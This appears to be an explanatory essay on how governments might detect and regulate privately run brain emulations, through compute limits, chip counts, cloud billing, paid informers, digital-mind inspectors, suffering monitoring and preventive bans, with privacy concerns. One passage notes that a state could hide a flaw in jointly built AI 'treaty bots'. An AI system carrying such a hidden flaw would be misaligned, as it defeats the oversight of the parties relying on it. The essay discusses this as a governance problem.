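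Later work covers only large installations. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, which Mauricio Baker, Gabriel Kulp and colleagues published in 2025, describes six ways of checking that states follow rules on AI, but only for projects with thousands of advanced chips. One uses security features in the chips, two use separate monitoring devices, and three depend on people, such as whistleblowers. The methods are largely independent, so a state that cheated would have to defeat several at once. But much of the equipment doesn't exist yet or hasn't been tested against a determined attacker.

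A draft treaty that MIRI researchers published in November 2025 sets a much lower limit, requiring monitoring of any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s. An emulation running at 10^18 operations a second would use more than 60 times that limit, however few chips it ran on. As chips improved, though, ordinary computers would pass the limit too, and governments would have to either raise it or monitor the public's computers.

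An emulation is easier to detect from a cloud company's billing records than from an electricity meter. The largest known AI data centre has the computing capacity of 1.5 million H100s, according to Epoch AI. If an emulation needs 10^18 operations a second, the centre could run 1,500 of them on 1,000 chips each, and one more or less would change its power use by less than 0.1%. But the cloud company charges each customer by the chip and the hour, so it knows which customers have kept 1,000 chips busy for a year. Curl and Rozenshtein therefore treat cloud providers as a separate target for regulation, one step down from chip makers.

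A provider could go further and classify workloads, working out what kind of job a customer is running from the pattern of computing, memory use and traffic between chips. In 2023 Shavit saw no straightforward way to distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate modelling. The two 2026 detectors described earlier can make that distinction quite well. A provider could probably train one to recognize large simulations of neurons too, but would find it harder to tell which simulations were people. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that cloud companies identify their foreign customers and report any who trained very powerful AI models. Such reporting would also have relied on knowing what customers were running.

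All of these plans need a reliable count of chips. Outsiders can estimate total sales fairly well from financial reports and company disclosures, as Epoch AI's *AI chips* does, but working out where the chips are now is harder. In 2025 Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand advanced AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000.

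These chips are large, expensive and made by very few companies, and the US government has strong reasons to keep track of them. Yet the highest estimate is at least ten times the lowest. If each emulation needed 1,000 chips, the low estimate would be enough hardware for ten hidden emulations and the middle estimate enough for 140. The location checks that Congress is considering might narrow the range for new chips sold abroad. Nobody keeps a comparable count of consumer graphics cards.

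### When one chip is enough

Better chips will eventually make an emulation too small to notice. If a chip does *P* operations a second, an emulation needs *C*, and chip performance doubles every *D* years, one chip will be enough after *D* × log2(*C*/*P*) years. Epoch AI finds that the performance of AI chips in 16-bit arithmetic, the kind they mostly use, has doubled every 2.3 years. The H100, launched in 2022, does about 10^15 operations a second. If an emulation needs 10^18, that is ten doublings, or 23 years at that rate, so a single chip could run an emulation in about 2045.

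The electricity signal could fade sooner. Energy efficiency has doubled every two years, according to Rahman. At that rate, the 0.7 megawatts would shrink to 7 kilowatts by about 2035 and to 700 watts by about 2042. Epoch AI estimates that chip performance per dollar has doubled every 1.7 years since 2023. If that continued, the price of the necessary computing power would fall a thousandfold by about 2040.

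These dates are only as reliable as the starting figure of 10^18. Each factor of ten moves the first date by 7.6 years. If the roadmap's inputs are right and the true figure is 10^19, one chip will be enough in about 2053. If an emulation has to track voltages along every branch of every neuron, the figure is 10^22 and the date is about 2075. Including the chemistry moves it close to 2100. Software improvements would make all of these dates earlier. For example, a program that updates a connection only when a signal arrives can do the same work with far fewer calculations than one that updates every connection at every step.

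The trends may not last that long either. Sandberg's 2014 simulations also covered energy, and from about 2050 many of them reach a physical limit on how little energy ordinary computing can use. In some simulations, the first emulation uses more electricity than the whole world produced at the time, and in others it uses very little. A living brain runs on about 20 watts, so hardware that does the same job without using a noticeable amount of electricity is evidently possible, but engineers may not know how to build it for a long time.

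Memory could remain a useful signal after power use stops being one. Between 2004 and 2024, the speed of the leading supercomputers grew about 42,000-fold, but their memory grew only about 540-fold. If memory keeps growing more slowly than speed, someone who buys thousands of terabytes of fast memory may stand out even when the processors fit under a desk.

In Sandberg's model, the chance that somebody has made a human emulation reaches 50% in 2064, assuming that emulation is possible at all. If 10^18 operations a second are enough, one of the best chips will by then have been able to run an emulation for almost twenty years, and electricity meters will never have been useful for finding a captive emulation held on its own. Meters could still help to find a large business, because even in 2045 a company running a thousand hidden emulations would need a thousand of the best chips and enough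 electricity to power them.

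## Inspectors, informers and proposals to govern private computers

An employee or former partner of someone running an emulation may know what the machine does, whereas an electricity meter can't distinguish an emulation from a heated pool. Software companies have relied on such informers for decades to find unlicensed copies of their programs. An informer doesn't need to understand the program or break encryption, and an enforcer who waits for a tip doesn't have to search the computers of people nobody suspects.

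### Licence audits and paid informers

The Business Software Alliance (BSA) has enforced copyright for companies such as Microsoft and Adobe since 1988. According to Redmond Channel Partner's *How the BSA Nets Piracy Suspects* (2007), BSA's investigations of businesses generally begin with a tip from an employee. Its lawyers then write to the firm, mention penalties of up to $150,000 for each infringed work, and offer to stay out of court if the firm audits its own computers. No law requires the firm to cooperate, but most firms do, and BSA uses the audit results to demand a settlement. If BSA suspects a firm will destroy evidence, it can ask a judge to approve a raid.

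BSA began paying informers in 2005. It offered up to $50,000 at first and up to $1 million by 2007, but would pay the full million only if a case brought in more than $15 million. Its largest case had brought in $3.5 million, and most informers received about $5,000, according to Redmond Channel Partner's *Software Piracy Fight Makes Enemies* (2007). About half of them didn't want any money. Law Journal Newsletters (2007) put BSA's settlements since the programme began at $22 million, from hundreds of companies. By 2014 BSA was receiving hundreds of tips a week in the United States, Canada, Britain and Australia, and about 30 a month in the Czech Republic (TorrentFreak's *Hundreds of Paid Informants Help to Rat Out Software Pirates*).

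So people do inform on their employers, even for modest rewards, but the tips led mostly to small offenders. Of the $13 million that BSA collected from North American companies in 2006, almost 90% came from small businesses. One of these, a ten-person architecture firm in Texas, paid $40,000. Its owner said employees had installed programs against company rules and the firm had lost receipts for software it had bought. BSA treats a program as pirated if the company can't produce a receipt, however old the purchase, so some of the companies it counted as pirates had probably paid for their software. Redmond Channel Partner also reports a worry that rewards tempt technical staff to let a problem grow and then report it. With emulations, a dishonest informer might even put a stolen scan on an employer's computer.

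In one year, courts in Europe, the Middle East and Africa authorised 1,372 raids for BSA. It collected almost €4 million and estimated the industry's losses to piracy at about €9.5 billion (Out-Law's *BSA wins €4 million in unlicensed software fines*). The fines were about 0.04% of the claimed losses, which suggests that BSA dealt with very few of the violations it believed existed. The percentage isn't a detection rate, though, because settlements and losses measure different things.

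### Counting what nobody admits to

BSA at least tries to estimate how much unlicensed software it fails to find. BSA's *Methodology* explains how its research partner, IDC, did this for 2017. IDC asked more than 20,000 computer users in 32 countries what software they had installed. If *N* computers received software in a year, with an average of *L* programs each, people installed *NL* programs. IDC then divided the value of legal software sales, *V*, by an average price, *P*, to estimate how many of those programs were legal. The estimated share without a licence is therefore 1 − *V*/(*PNL*).

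The result is sensitive to small errors. Suppose 80 million of 100 million installed programs are legal, so the true unlicensed share is 20%. If IDC's average price is 5% too high, it will count only 76.2 million legal programs and report a share of 23.8%. That 3.8-point error is about as large as the decline in BSA's figure for the United States, from 22% in 2003 to 18% in 2013. The decline could still be real if the same error occurred every year.

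In 2010 the US Government Accountability Office reported that experts were concerned about BSA's earlier estimates because BSA counted every unlicensed copy as a lost sale, although many users would never have paid the full price. That inflates the estimated losses but doesn't affect the estimated share of software that was unlicensed. The experts also questioned how BSA extended its results to countries it hadn't surveyed. The 2017 edition covered more than 110 economies, so IDC had to fill most of the gaps with earlier surveys or figures from similar countries.

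Seizure counts cannot replace such estimates. GAO found that, among the 25 largest American ports, the three with the highest seizure rates seized over 100 times more counterfeit goods per dollar of relevant imports than the five with the lowest. The difference seems to have come largely from how hard and how skilfully customs officers looked. Similarly, raids on hidden emulations might increase only because a government had hired more inspectors.

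It is hard to tell whether the informers reduced piracy. BSA's Czech spokesman partly credited the rewards for a fall in the share of the country's software that was unlicensed, from 37% in 2011 to 34% in 2013. But the American share had stayed at 21% from 2004 until at least 2007, while BSA was introducing and increasing its rewards. Worldwide, 37% of installed PC software was still unlicensed in 2017, according to TorrentFreak's *PC Software Piracy Decreases Worldwide But Remains Rampant* (2018).

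Informers are most useful against crimes that many people know about. If each insider independently has a 5% chance of reporting a crime in a given year, a company with 20 insiders has a 64% chance of being reported. For two friends who share a stolen scan, the chance is about 10%, and someone who has told nobody has no insider to report them. The emulation would have the strongest reason to inform, but its captor would control whether it could send a message.

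### A server in a bedroom

Police sometimes catch people who share their secret only with strangers. From 2015 a South Korean man, Jong Woo Son, ran Welcome to Video, a website that sold videos of child sexual abuse. It was a hidden service, meaning that its traffic went through a chain of other computers so that visitors couldn't see where the server was. Customers paid in Bitcoin.

The site's pages exposed the server's real internet address, which belonged to an account at Son's home. Investigators also used Bitcoin's public ledger to trace many of the site's payments to exchanges that knew their customers' names. In March 2018 police arrested Son and seized the server.

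In October 2019 the US Department of Justice announced that the operation had led to the arrest of at least 337 of the site's users worldwide and the rescue of at least 23 children. Police had recovered more than 250,000 distinct videos. About 45% of those analysed by then contained images the authorities hadn't seen before, so a search for known files would have missed them.

This is an encouraging result for enforcement, because the police found a server in a private home, behind a website designed to hide it, without searching every home in South Korea. But they could find Son only because he was running a business. Customers had to connect to his server and pay him, and both activities left traces. Someone who sold access to tortured emulations would face similar risks, but a person who kept one emulation offline and sold nothing would leave no address or payment to follow. A South Korean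 court also gave Son only 18 months in prison, which might not deter many people even if most offenders were caught.

### Monitoring any computer that could hold a mind

Bostrom and Shulman propose that society must be able to govern what happens on any hardware that could hold digital minds, "including by monitoring privately owned computers". Digital minds here are conscious beings realised in software, whether emulations or other kinds of AI. They put this forward "very tentatively", like the rest of their propositions, and say they aren't ready to endorse it with confidence.

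Their main reason is that someone could create, imprison, mistreat or kill a digital mind entirely inside a computer, where nobody else would see it. They suggest that digital minds may need something like the services that protect children from abuse. Software piracy could amount to kidnapping, and it could also ruin a set of copies who earn a living from their skills. Most of the economy might eventually move into computers, and wage, safety and drug laws would then have to apply there too.

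To limit the intrusion, Bostrom and Shulman suggest using a digital mind as the inspector. It would have full access to the computer, report whether a crime was taking place, and then, like the treaty teams in Shulman's earlier paper, forget everything else it had seen. Its source code could be public, so that both the computer's owner and the state could check how it worked. This could be a real improvement in privacy over a search by a human officer, who can't forget private details on request.

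How much privacy owners keep depends on who chooses the inspector's question. A yes-or-no answer reveals at most one bit, but 20 such answers can distinguish more than a million possibilities. A government that could change the question at each visit could find out almost anything, for instance which members of a banned party had written to each other. The law would have to fix the question in advance, and owners would need a way to confirm that the inspector on their computer was asking it.

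Publishing an inspector's code may not be enough to show what it does. Ken Thompson's compiler showed that a program can differ from its published source code, and an inspector's mind might be too complicated for most people to understand. Bostrom and Shulman raise a similar problem with "treaty bots", AI systems that two rival states would build together to enforce an agreement. The less skilled state may miss a flaw that the other has hidden in the design. They suggest that the less skilled side could design the bot and the more skilled side check it. For home inspections, a civil liberties group might build the inspector and the police approve it, provided the group was capable of building one.

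### What the inspector would be allowed to see

An inspector with "full access" can examine everything on the machine, but somebody has to verify that access. If the inspector runs on the owner's computer, the owner controls the hardware that supplies all its data. Remote attestation might confirm that the inspector was running on a machine nobody had tampered with, but the attacks of 2025 showed that people with physical access can forge attestation reports. Officers could avoid this problem by connecting their own equipment to the owner's disks. That would be much more like an ordinary police search, and they might still find encrypted files that only the owner could open. Bostrom and Shulman acknowledge that wider use of cryptography might make some things easier to hide.

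Sending a digital mind into a suspect's computer would also put the inspector in danger. An owner who controls the hardware could copy the inspector and hold it captive, which is the crime it was sent to detect. Sending copies to a billion homes would deliver one to every owner willing to do this. The inspector would be safer staying on police hardware and examining data from the suspect's machine, but then it would have to trust that the data were complete.

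A bigger gap is that inspectors can visit only declared computers. If a government registered 99.9% of a billion machines, a million would remain unregistered. That is more than enough for 1,000 offenders, who have the strongest reason to avoid registration. Inspecting the other 999 million might therefore miss every offender. Registration would still help if owning an undeclared machine were a crime, because police who found one wouldn't have to prove what it had been running.

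The cost of inspections would depend on the price of emulation hardware. If emulations did the inspecting and spent an hour a year on each of a billion machines, about 114,000 of them would have to work around the clock. At 0.7 megawatts each, they would need 80 gigawatts, the output of about 80 large nuclear reactors. If a single 700-watt chip could run an emulation, they would need only 80 megawatts. Mass inspection would therefore become affordable at about the same time as private emulations. Inspectors would still need a complete register of machines and reliable access to them.

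### How to tell whether an emulation is suffering

In some cases, finding a running emulation would be enough to establish an offence, because running a stolen scan could be illegal however the emulation was treated. But at a company licensed to run emulations, an inspector would also have to find out whether any of them were suffering.

In 2022 the philosophers Bradford Saad and Adam Bradley proposed Access Monitor Prevent, a strategy for preventing suffering in digital systems. Builders could create an advanced digital system only if there was a reliable way to access information about what its experiences were like. They would then monitor its internal states and prevent it from entering any that indicated suffering.

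Access depends on Saad and Bradley's functional connectedness test. A digital system passes if some normally functioning human could be turned into it through small steps that leave the fine-grained workings of the mind unchanged. Each step may replace at most a tenth of the system. Nobody has to carry out the conversion, but the laws of nature must allow every stage.

Their reason for thinking that a system that passes will have humanlike experiences is an argument by the philosopher David Chalmers, known as the dancing qualia argument. (Qualia are the felt qualities of experience, such as how red looks.) It runs roughly as follows:

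1. Imagine a person looking at a red apple while surgeons replace their neurons with silicon chips that do the same jobs.
2. Suppose that the fully silicon brain at the end has a very different experience, and sees the apple as green.
3. Somewhere in the series there must then be two neighbouring stages between which the experience changes considerably.
4. Build a switch that moves the person back and forth between those two stages. The colour of the apple now flips each time.
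5. Both stages work in the same way, so the person behaves as if nothing had happened. Asked whether anything odd is going on, they say no.
6. It is hard to believe that a rational, attentive person could fail to notice such a change. So the silicon brain's experience probably isn't very different from the human's.

The third step is a weak point, since a large change could be spread over many stages and be too slight to notice at any of them. The ten per cent limit helps because ten steps are enough to replace the whole brain, so at least one should account for a tenth of the total difference. Whether a person would notice a tenth of the difference between red and green is debatable, and Saad and Bradley claim only that the experiences wouldn't be very different.

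Some theories of consciousness also conflict with the conclusion. Integrated information theory, for example, ties consciousness to the physical structure of the machine, so a digital copy that behaved just like a person might feel nothing. Saad and Bradley see this as a reason to doubt the theory, but a supporter of the theory could just as well doubt the argument instead.

The strategy suits emulations because they are built to copy how a brain works. A language model has a very different structure, so it would almost certainly fail the test. If an emulation passed, scientists could look for the same signs of suffering in it as in a living brain. They could then shield it from whatever caused the suffering, or change how it processed painful events. But they couldn't just delete the parts that produce pain, because the result would no longer be functionally connected to a normally functioning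 human, and scientists could no longer use the argument to infer how it felt.

These rules could make the first emulation difficult to build. Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, imagine Emma, an emulation that engineers build from the scans of thousands of volunteers. Before she can think clearly, Emma goes through the equivalent of about a million years of trial and error in a state like dreaming or psychosis. An emulation in that state would probably fail the functional connectedness test, so Access Monitor Prevent would forbid creating it. It is unclear how a laboratory could get from a first attempt to a working mind without creating such emulations.

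Monitoring could also harm the mind it was meant to protect. Emma's makers confine her, watch her and alter her goals to keep humans safe, and Bradley and Saad argue that such treatment can be deeply wrong. A permanent record of someone's mental states would be a serious intrusion, even if it were kept only to check for pain.

The strategy requires builders to cooperate by showing that a system passes the test before they run it, letting others observe its states, and intervening when it starts to suffer. Saad and Bradley point out that using the strategy in only some places could still reduce the risk. It would not protect an emulation that no one else knew about, and a captor who wanted the emulation to suffer would not use the strategy.

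Finding an emulation and recognising its suffering are therefore separate problems, and progress on one may not help with the other. Inspectors with a perfect theory of consciousness would still have to find the computer in a cellar, and once they found it, the emulated mouse running on it might have been altered so much that no expert could say whether it was in pain.

### Surprise inspections by agreement

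People worried about private cruelty to emulations long before there were detailed proposals for preventing it. In an online forum debate from around 2011, one participant observed that many players of The Sims, a computer game about simulated families, enjoy tormenting their characters. The participant asked what would stop people from doing the same to emulations. Others suggested putting a benevolent AI in charge of all computers, making emulations impossible to copy, giving them control over their own experiences so that a captor could only delete them, or changing human nature. One expected emulation crime to persist like other crime, with a permanent underworld and a continuing need for police.

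The most specific proposal was an association that anyone could join. Members would deal only with one another and let the association inspect their computers at random, without warning. It would expel anyone who had mistreated an emulation and use violence to prevent outsiders from getting the technology to make emulations.

Anti-cheat software relies on a similar threat of exclusion, and works best where players badly want to stay in the game. Suppose inspectors visit a share *i* of members each year, detect a share *d* of the violations on the computers they visit, and expel the offenders. If a member would gain *B* from a year of violation and lose *L* by being expelled, the threat deters a purely self-interested member when *idL* is greater than *B*. If inspectors visit one member in ten and find half of the violations, the loss from expulsion has to be more than 20 times the gain from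 a year of violation. An association that included most of the economy might be able to impose a loss that large. A small one would have little to take away, and its members could still keep an undeclared computer somewhere else.

Another participant compared the plan to an association whose members accepted random searches of their homes for abused children, spouses and pets, and said they didn't expect to see such an association soon. Somebody replied that it already exists and is called government. Someone countered that police need a reason to enter a home, which is very different from knowing that an audit could happen at any moment. Participants also asked how an inspector would distinguish torture from a harsh simulation that someone had chosen to experience.

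The rule about violence implies that voluntary inspection doesn't reach people who refuse to join. The association would have to act like a state against them and find their hidden computers itself.

### The case for waiting

A government could avoid some of these problems by preventing the creation of digital minds, at least for now. Saad argues for this in a series of essays. *Three kinds of digital minds governance* distinguishes between preventing the creation of digital minds, protecting those that exist, and integrating them into society with rights to vote or own property. Saad thinks prevention looks easiest in the near term. People don't yet care much about digital minds and don't know how to treat them well, so creating many of them would probably lead to mistreatment on a large scale. Prevention might also appeal to people who only want to make AI safe for humans.

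Saad wants prevention to be provisional. *Provisionally Preventive Digital Minds Governance* lists conditions that might end it, such as reliable ways to monitor a digital mind's welfare, agreement among experts about which systems are conscious, or institutions able to protect digital minds. Saad hasn't decided which conditions to adopt.

Prevention can also stop short of a complete ban. In *Does preventive digital minds governance require a ban* (2026), Saad suggests taxing AI systems according to how many signs of consciousness they have, or requiring a licence above some threshold. Developers might then choose designs with fewer such signs, if they gave up little by doing so. This seems more promising for language models than for emulations. An emulation has to reproduce how the brain works, so its builder can't leave out whatever makes the brain conscious. A tax or licence would probably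 prevent emulations only by making some projects too expensive or troublesome to start.

Prevention would make an inspector's job simpler. If nobody could legally run a human emulation, any running emulation would be a violation, and the inspector wouldn't have to decide whether it was suffering. There would also be fewer scans to steal. But the policy would rule out emulated police, and it would rule out Bostrom and Shulman's inspector if that inspector was conscious. A government would have to use human officers or AI systems it was confident weren't conscious.

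Saad warns that the policy could also backfire, because developers might move to other countries or hide the signs that inspectors look for. In his 1994 essay, Hanson also expects bans mainly to delay emulation and drive copying underground. Bradley and Saad concede that not creating such systems "may be unrealistic", but they argue for delay until people have resolved the ethical problems.

A commenter on one of Saad's essays objected that digital minds might well have good lives, in which case every year of waiting wastes a great deal of happiness. If good and bad lives were equally likely and equally important, the commenter saw little reason to fear creating such minds. This is a fair challenge to a permanent ban, but Saad's version could end once there was good evidence that the lives would be worth living. A society can also start creating minds later more easily than it can undo the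 mistake of having created millions. The commenter's optimism also depends on how companies would treat useful AI systems, so it is little reassurance about someone who creates a mind in order to hurt it.

### Privacy and concentrated power

Searching every private computer would be more intrusive in a world of digital minds than it is now. An emulated person's computer would be both their home and their brain, so a search with full access could expose their thoughts. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that the law may need to restrict even harm that takes place entirely in an AI's private thought, because an advanced AI might be able to create conscious beings within its own mind and abuse them.

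They answer the privacy objection with the inspector that forgets. One could also answer that privacy has never entitled anyone to keep a prisoner, and that courts already let police enter a home when there is good evidence of abuse. This argument is convincing for a search based on a tip or a suspicious payment, but it gives much less support to routine inspections of a billion homes, almost all of which would contain no prisoner. As in the earlier example of a billion computers, even if the inspector were very accurate, most of the people it accused would be innocent, and a report of only "yes" or "no" would make it hard for them to defend themselves.

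The more serious objection is that a government able to inspect every computer and stop any program could also shut down opposition parties, newspapers and encrypted messages. If its inspectors were copies of one loyal officer, as in Shulman's plan for emulated police, it would have little reason to fear resignations or leaks. Bostrom and Shulman acknowledge that such technology could make despots harder to overthrow and reduce their need to consider anyone else's interests. They want several groups in society to supervise AI security forces jointly, and active measures to prevent a coup.

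Supporters of monitoring can reply that leaving computers unmonitored would also harm people. If hardware became cheap enough, private captors could hold more people than all the world's prisons do today, and nobody would ever hear from them. That is a strong reason to want enforcement, but not necessarily to trust a particular government with it. Joint supervision works only while the supervisors remain independent, and a ruler who gained control of the inspectors could use them against the supervisors. The ruler would also decide which computers were exempt from inspection, and could run captive emulations on them.
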